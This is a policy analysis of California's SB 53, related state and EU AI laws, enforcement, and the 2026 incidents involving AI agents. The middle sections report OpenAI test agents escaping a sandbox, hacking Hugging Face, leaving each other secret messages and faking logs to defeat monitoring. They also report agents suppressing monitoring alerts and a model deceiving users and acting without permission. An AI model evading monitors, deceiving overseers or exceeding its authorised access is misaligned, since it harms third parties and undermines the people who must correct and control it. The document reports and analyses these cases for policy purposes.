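No official ruling on the allegation appears to have followed by the beginning of December 2026. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had examined SB 53, had already raised broader doubts about compliance at a hearing on 10 August, seven months after the law took effect. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said, according to Mission Local. She wasn't claiming that companies were breaking the law, but SB 53 was meant to make developers' conduct visible, and one of the best-placed legislators in the state couldn't tell whether they were obeying it.

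### Promises weakened while the laws were in force

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if a model became dangerous before suitable safeguards were in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

Gallagher recounts two reasons the company gave. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Employees had a reason not to find danger, because finding it could have forced a ruinous delay. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

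A less drastic promise might produce more honest tests. But Anthropic also removed the clearest consequence of a bad result. It's hard to see why a company that found it too hard to pause in 2026 would find it easier later, with more money at stake. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from making the change. Anthropic had designated a different document for compliance with the law, and a company may weaken even that document if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it had argued that a law would stop companies from gaining an advantage by cutting back their safety work. The law could not do so for commitments to pause because it never required companies to make them.

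Other companies technically kept their promises but interpreted them in their own favor. In February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, that scored 84.6% on a difficult set of puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson said that the existing evaluations still applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model. Google said that it had done additional evaluations before the launch, so it may have tested the update without publishing a report.

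xAI's conduct was harder to defend, though it came before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025 the company published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 now gives California a way to challenge that kind of excuse. But it also gives a company a reason to leave out numerical limits, which are the easiest promises to enforce.

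These cases show that requiring companies to follow their own rules provides little protection when following them would put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Still, without the laws, companies might have weakened more promises, and OpenAI might never have published one about loss of control.

### Signs of changed practice

The most striking change of practice in 2026 came in September, when OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor had and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter post by thezvi that quotes the *Wall Street Journal*.

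OpenAI's Governance Framework says the company won't release a model whose remaining risk is too high, so holding the model back was consistent with a commitment that California could enforce. But the reported explanations don't mention the law. Sam Altman said it was a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. After a summer of embarrassing incidents, OpenAI had strong reasons to hold the model back even without SB 53.

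Some real changes may be hidden from the public. Large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, so outsiders can't tell whether these contain careful analysis or only brief reassurances. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must publish yearly anonymised reports on critical safety incidents, which should help a little.

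A company that follows its framework perfectly may still misjudge the danger. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats a framework as a kind of measuring instrument. Nobody can observe the risk of a catastrophe directly, so a company infers it from tests and then assigns the model to a level. The inference can fail if, for example, testers are less inventive than criminals, or if several models that seem safe alone are dangerous in combination. Kasirzadeh analyzed the first version of Anthropic's policy, but both problems apply to any framework that relies on testing models one at a time. Lower reported risk levels therefore wouldn't prove that the risk had fallen.

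### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have imposed any penalty under SB 53 by the beginning of December 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November under public-nuisance and unfair-competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his complaint in the suit that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, even a state with a disclosure law may have to go to court to get basic evidence.

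The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order the companies to make changes. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that would be up to $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also fine companies for misleading answers to its requests for information, so they have reason to take those requests seriously even if the public never sees them. It doesn't appear to have fined any developer in the first four months, but that is too short a time to judge it. Companies also have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

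Both authorities need people who understand frontier models well enough to notice a bad answer. In California, those people will also have to settle questions that Ziosi's report raises about applying SB 53, such as how detailed a framework should be and how to sort through incident reports. Hiring them is difficult because the state is competing with the companies it supervises for a small group of experts. One contributor to the report has since joined Cal OES, but another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, has gone to Anthropic, and a third, Dean Ball, has gone to OpenAI.

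Outside auditors could do some of the work. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on AI auditors that legislators had been considering since 2025. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits that companies need in order to comply with state law. These auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or audit a company in which they have a financial interest that could impair their objectivity. Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the laws' deadlines about a year early. But unlike the Illinois law, neither California law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

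Gallagher doubts that audits will achieve much without better standards. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework requires so little. Gallagher's model for better standards is American financial reporting, in which an expert non-profit body writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Ball's objection that AI changes too fast for officials to write good standards applies less to an expert body that can revise them quickly.

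Governments and companies are moving towards common standards. On 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards for developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. Common standards would make it harder for one company to gain an advantage by weakening its promises, as Anthropic feared its competitors would. But if the three companies control the body and no regulator can reject its work, they will still write the rules that others judge them by.

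## What did the 2026 incidents with AI agents show about the laws?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own systems got into outside organisations' computers without permission. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those cases either. The legislature foresaw such events, since its findings name hacking and loss of control, but most of the reporting rules it wrote apply only after a model has killed or injured someone.

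About 700 agents joined the attack. SB 53 relies on developers to report what goes wrong. In this case, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI, the developer, connected it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the attack

SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four clauses.

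| What counts as a critical safety incident | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody appears to have been hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Almost certainly not, because the damage was too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No, for lack of an injury |
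| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The clause on catastrophic risk describes what OpenAI's agents did well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the law's minimum of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage still applies. On the natural reading, an attack that cost Hugging Face $900 million would not have been reportable under this clause.

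The deception clause is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require injury. Independent investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat OpenAI's monitoring. KQED reads the exclusion for evaluations as covering OpenAI's test. But the law, in AGORA's copy, excludes only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure how well the models could hack.

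The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which SB 53 leaves open to two readings. If the agents' conduct itself had to make a catastrophe more likely, stealing the answers to a test hardly qualifies. If the conduct only had to reveal that the danger was greater than people had thought, the fact that hundreds of agents attacked another company together without their developer noticing is fairly strong evidence.

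State officials took the narrower view. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Limiting reports in this way is reasonable, since an office that receives hundreds of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. But the attack on Hugging Face was not trivial, and the statement doesn't address the deception clause.

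The public might not have learned much from a required report anyway. SB 53 requires little more than the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and why the incident qualifies. It also exempts the reports from California's public records law. OpenAI voluntarily published far more, and gave access to investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models.

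But OpenAI set the terms of that access. The investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore contains a good deal about the agents but very little about whether OpenAI was careless, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

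### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's final text mostly supports him. It defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of several ways, including a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both fit the attack on Hugging Face. The definition did not require that anyone be hurt, and it did not exclude evaluations. OpenAI would have had to inform the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred.

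OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. The models would also have had to exceed the bill's cost and computation thresholds. OpenAI's most capable models probably did, but the company doesn't usually publish the figures. Even so, a developer would have taken a much greater legal risk by staying silent under SB 1047 than under SB 53.

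It is much less certain whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin, who worked on the bill and is now general counsel of Encode, argues that it would have led to mandatory audits and obliged companies to take further measures against loss of control. The first audits would have been due in 2026, and a good auditor might have asked about the irregular activity in May. But the bill's ban on using unreasonably risky models exempted training and evaluation, so OpenAI could have run the same test. The requirement that companies be able to shut down their models would not have helped until someone at OpenAI realised that the agents had escaped.

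A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local, more modestly, that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. This is plausible, because officials would have had time to discover problems with the audits and reports before the summer of 2026. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed the bill in 2024, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level, but Congress had passed no law requiring OpenAI to report the attack either.

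Wiener told KQED in July that the weaker law, SB 53, was still strong, although he didn't consider the work finished.

### Reporting rules in New York, Illinois and the EU

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, had a definition of a reportable incident very similar to SB 1047's. An incident counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, for example because a model had acted on its own or a company's controls had failed. That definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but a few months before the attack, the amendments that brought the act into line with California's law replaced it with one modelled on SB 53's. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, which is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the deadline applies only to incidents that meet the new definition.

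Illinois also largely copied California's law, so its reporting duty probably has a similar gap. The yearly outside audit it requires may be more useful in such cases, because an auditor can examine a failure of controls that the developer had no duty to report. Governor Pritzker signed the law only days before the attack, too late for an audit to have found anything.

The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly than other current AI laws. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report these incidents "without undue delay". They include serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day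 deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks. This category is the closest match to what happened at Hugging Face.

But the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the European market. At the time of the attack, one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was at the start of its release, and the other was unreleased. OpenAI could therefore argue that Article 55 did not apply, at least to the unreleased model. The Commission also could not enforce these duties until 2 August, three weeks after the attack. European law defined an incident better than American law did, but it was weakest at the stage of development when this one occurred.

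SB 53 has fewer problems with unreleased models. Its definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on release, and Cal OES's reporting form has to include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The failure in California happened mainly because companies only have to report incidents that meet the law's requirement for harm.

### OpenAI's request to widen SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

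OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that organisation's confidential information. This would be an improvement, because the word "could" means that conduct would qualify without first causing deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's definition would also exclude an agent that escaped from a test but stayed inside the company's own network, although that is the warning a regulator would most like to have. It would probably also exclude an agent that took over a public website without reaching any confidential information. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After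 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Under its own definition, OpenAI would not have had to tell the state about that unless an outside organisation's data was also at risk.

OpenAI's voluntary policy went further. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents that promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. But Reuters also found that OpenAI and other developers had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after outside researchers had found them.

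### The attorney general's suit

Attorney General Rob Bonta could act against OpenAI without a critical safety incident. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older, general laws and not SB 53.

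The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI let the agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint covers access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

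Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. According to the complaint, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment.

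Bonta has asked the court to make OpenAI test its models safely, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of these as one violation, the two defendants would owe up to about $400,000 in total, which is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The court might count many more violations, such as one for each misleading statement or each customer who saw it. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more to the company than the penalties.

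OpenAI says the suit seems to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer has found, CBS News reports. That is a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, though a widespread practice can still be negligent. The company had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. No court had ruled on Bonta's claims by the start of December.

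### Does general law make special statutes unnecessary?

The suit could encourage people who doubt that AI needs its own laws. Legislators had tried to predict which incidents would matter and guessed wrong, while laws written long before modern AI let the state act. General laws have no computation threshold and aren't limited to a list of catastrophes. They also apply to other kinds of harm. In June, Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT for negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

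General law has serious weaknesses as a way to prevent catastrophes. Courts usually apply it after something has gone wrong, and the worst harms from AI might be too large for any company to pay for. Lawsuits are also slow. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, in a case that centered on public nuisance, and the companies settled in 2019. The models OpenAI is testing now will be obsolete long before a case of that length ends.

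The state also has to learn of an incident before it can sue. Bonta could investigate because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and both companies had published accounts of it. Even after his subpoena, his office said that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". A company that hid a similar breach might never face a suit. Of all the parts of a special statute, reporting rules are the hardest for general law to replace.

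General law also gives careful developers little guidance. A judge weighing the danger of a test against its social value may reach a sensible answer, but other companies can't predict it. An order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, although Anthropic and Meta have had similar failures. A statute could set the same rule for all of them and let specialists update it.

The two kinds of law can support each other. Bonta's fraud claim depends on what OpenAI told the public about its safety practices, so a company that had made no promises would be less vulnerable to such a claim. SB 53 requires large developers to make these statements. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so clearer duties for AI developers could make suits under it easier to win. The suit is therefore a good reason to keep general remedies and not exempt AI companies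 from them, but it does little to undercut the case for better reporting rules.

### Newsom's order and the report of November 2026

On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI laws by 16 November. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), Newsom wanted advice on placing outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independently verifying companies' safety frameworks and requiring a "kill switch" for emergencies. He also asked how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, would have required annual audits and a way to shut models down.

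The result was an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state published on 18 November. The four outside experts who advised on it included Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies AI regulation.

The report recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards. This would reverse the central choice in SB 53, which lets each developer write the framework that the state then enforces. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), independent testing would take place throughout training, development and deployment. Testing before release is also more relevant to the summer's incidents than another check on finished products.

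**Auditors.** The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation, reports that the panel also wants the state to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers so that developers keep working with them. A state-assigned auditor could more easily refuse limits like those OpenAI placed on the Hugging Face investigation. The state would still need to find enough qualified people who weren't already working for the companies.

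**Incident reports.** Under the report's proposals, developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. The report would also expand the list of reportable incidents, which would matter more than the shorter deadline. Whistleblower protections would extend to former employees and to contractors, whom legislators had dropped from SB 53.

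**Emergency shutdown.** The state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model if the company could not or would not contain it. Companies would plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access to a model, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an account of the report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Independent specialists would test these plans regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. An order would stay in force while the company appealed.

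Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense in an emergency, since a model could do great damage in the meantime. But if officials had made a mistake, customers would suffer until the appeal ended. The report treats a complete shutdown as a last resort and acknowledges that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.

The state also could not have ordered a shutdown in time to stop the Hugging Face attack, because nobody knew which company's models to shut down. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A kill switch is useful only if someone is monitoring the models well enough to know when to use it.

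**AI that builds AI.** The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI and require developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to automated AI research. Supporters fear that if models design their own successors, AI could advance faster than people can check it. The incidents are weaker evidence for this proposal than for better reporting, because the agents broke into other systems and did not design new models. A cap would be hard to define, since engineers already use AI for ordinary programming. Disclosure would be a sensible first step, because the state could learn how common the practice is before deciding what to limit.

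The report deals only with catastrophic risk, but it is much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Newsom has not answered his earlier objection that rules for the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The most likely reason he changed his mind is that loss of control had become a news event. He also had a political motive, since many people expect him to run for president, and he has contrasted California's plans with President Trump's reliance on the companies.

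### The bill that Newsom wanted before leaving office

On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation based on the report and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* describes the legislation's main provisions as outside oversight of large developers and emergency shutdown authority. Newsom was confident the next administration would act but thought it would take "five, six months" longer, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

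The legislative calendar made his deadline very hard to meet. California's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, and all pending bills expired. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December, mainly to organise itself, then recess until 4 January, when Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, thought a special session in December was unlikely, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

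At the beginning of December, the legislature had passed none of the proposals. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). He did not name them, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom also planned to issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing to carry out the laws. Such an order can't impose new standards on AI companies or give the state a shutdown power that the legislature has not granted.

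The decision is therefore largely up to Becerra, who has called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. He could call a special session, which would let new laws take effect sooner. A bill passed in the ordinary 2027 session would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent. Until a new law takes effect, an attack like the one on Hugging Face could again fall outside SB 53's duty to report.

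## Does regulation aimed at frontier models neglect present-day harms?

The report that California published in November 2026 deals only with catastrophic risk, although Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring whether an AI system makes critical decisions about people. Critics of frontier regulation have raised similar objections since 2023, arguing that fear of catastrophe draws public attention away from harms AI already causes and uses up legislators' time and regulators' budgets. They also argue that computation thresholds leave out the smaller systems that do much of the damage today, and that the term "safety" has come to exclude bias and working conditions.

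Critics often treat these claims as one, but each requires different evidence. Experiments have found little evidence that fear of catastrophe distracts the public from present-day harms. The claim about thresholds is clearly true, though other laws can cover what frontier laws leave out. The claims about legislators and the meaning of "safety" are harder to judge, and are much more accurate for some governments than for others.

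### Public attention

Three days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. The four had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought its warnings about "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted regulators to make companies document their training data and answer for what their products generate.

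The statement was a little unfair to the pause letter, which had also raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* argued more carefully that these risks were real but the letter had misdescribed them. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Bender argued that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and that the danger to humanity was imaginary.

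Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about AI's present-day harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

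Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| Rating | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
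| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested.

The existential headlines raised fear of catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the other three rows should show falls, but only one figure does. In May 2024, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This fall narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, which was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses and a few were likely to look true by chance. The fall did not recur in June, but half the people in the May study were British and everyone in the June study was American, so the repeat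 is weaker evidence about Britain.

Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and similarly concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure. If they are right, such warnings are probably too weak to distract most people much from other concerns.

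The experiments are limited because reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following the news for two years, and because a rating scale lets people report worry about every risk at once. Still, critics who say the public is being distracted now need evidence of their own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds similar gaps in other versions of the argument. For example, some critics say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, but ChatGPT could have caused the investment, and the investment could then have caused the fear. Even if talk of extinction did increase investment, that would not necessarily take attention away from present harms.

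Some defenders of the safety movement have claimed too much in reply. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the Hoes and Gilardi result as proof that existential risk does not distract from immediate harms at all. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" occurring at the expense of present problems.

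### Legislators' time and public money

A survey respondent can worry about both kinds of harm without giving anything up, but a legislative committee can't hear every bill, and its staff can learn only so many subjects. A regulator that hires an expert on pathogens may have no money left for one on housing discrimination. So lawmakers could stop working on biased software even while the public remained worried about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's finding about individuals but leaves the question open for institutions, including how they set agendas and allocate funds.

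This is the version of the argument that the AI Now Institute has pressed hardest. Sarah Myers West, then its managing director, said of the pause letter that dwelling on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute, *Elon Musk and Several Other Technologists Call for a Pause on Training*). Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) add in *Artificial Power* that warnings of catastrophe "narrowed the scope for policy intervention" and turned a broad discussion about AI in society into a quarrel over whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

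Britain fits this criticism best. Three of the four round tables on risk at the Bletchley summit covered subjects related to catastrophe, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers had said at the outset that existing national and international processes were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation. The government gave its frontier taskforce £100 million, and in February 2024 it offered £10 million to help existing regulators, which deal with matters such as discrimination and data protection, prepare for AI. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

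Evidence from Congress suggests that concern about frontier models has not displaced work on present-day harms. Only one of the nine closed forums on AI that Senator Schumer held in late 2023 was about doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Congress has still not passed a frontier law, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Brennan and colleagues themselves count Biden's executive order among the "bright spots" of federal policy, because it made agencies more accountable for the AI they buy and use. The same order introduced reporting requirements for frontier developers.

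Private funding for work on present-day harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on such work.

### What states passed beside their frontier laws

States provide a better test than Congress because three of them, California, New York and Illinois, have passed frontier laws. If those laws displaced others, these states should have done less about present-day harms than one would otherwise expect. The table lists some of the main bills in these and a few other states.

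| Subject | Enacted | Vetoed, stalled or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and children | New York: companion chatbot law (2025). California: SB 243 (2025); SB 1119, AB 1709 and AB 226 (2026) | California: AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) |
| Work | Illinois: HB 3773 (2024). California: SB 947 (2026) | California: SB 7 (vetoed 2025) |
| Therapy | Illinois: HB 1806 (2025) | California: SB 903 (vetoed 2026) |
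| Discrimination in several fields, such as jobs, loans and housing | Colorado: SB 24-205 (2024) | Colorado: SB 24-205 (delayed 2025, replaced 2026). California: AB 331 (2023), AB 2930 (2024) and AB 1018 (2025) stalled. Virginia: HB 2094 (vetoed 2025). Texas: HB 1709 (narrowed 2025) |

The table is only a selection, and a full count of state bills by subject would be better evidence. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a count of more than 131 state AI laws by 2024, but it is not divided by subject. None of those laws could have been a frontier law, though, because California enacted the first one in September 2025.

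Legislators have moved fastest on chatbots and children. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Newsom signed SB 243 that October, two weeks after SB 53. It requires companies offering companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The companies must also remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is a machine. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, imposes similar duties and requires the reminders for adults too.

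California went further in 2026. According to Mondaq, SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue the company. AB 1709 bans addictive features for users under 16 on the online platforms it covers, and AB 226 replaces the state's existing law on children's data with stricter rules. SB 1119 is tougher in two respects than SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, which requires no audits and gives victims no new right to sue.

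**Work.** Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in October 2025, saying it was too broad. A year later he signed a successor, SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. California's labour federation sponsored the new bill, and the Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. California's Civil Rights Council also issued rules confirming that the state's law against job discrimination applies to automated systems. They took effect two days after Newsom signed SB 53.

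The critics' best evidence concerns discrimination. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan tried three times to pass a California bill that would have made companies assess whether automated systems discriminate in important decisions. Her second attempt, AB 2930, died in the last days of August 2024, the same week that the legislature passed SB 1047. Her third, AB 1018, stalled in September 2025, the month that SB 53 passed. The timing alone doesn't show that legislators chose the frontier-model bills over the discrimination bills.

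But her first attempt, AB 331, failed in May 2023, before Senator Wiener had introduced SB 1047. Similar bills also failed or were weakened in states that had no frontier law. Virginia's governor vetoed one in March 2025, and Texas legislators reduced HB 1709 to a law that prohibits only intentional discrimination by private companies.

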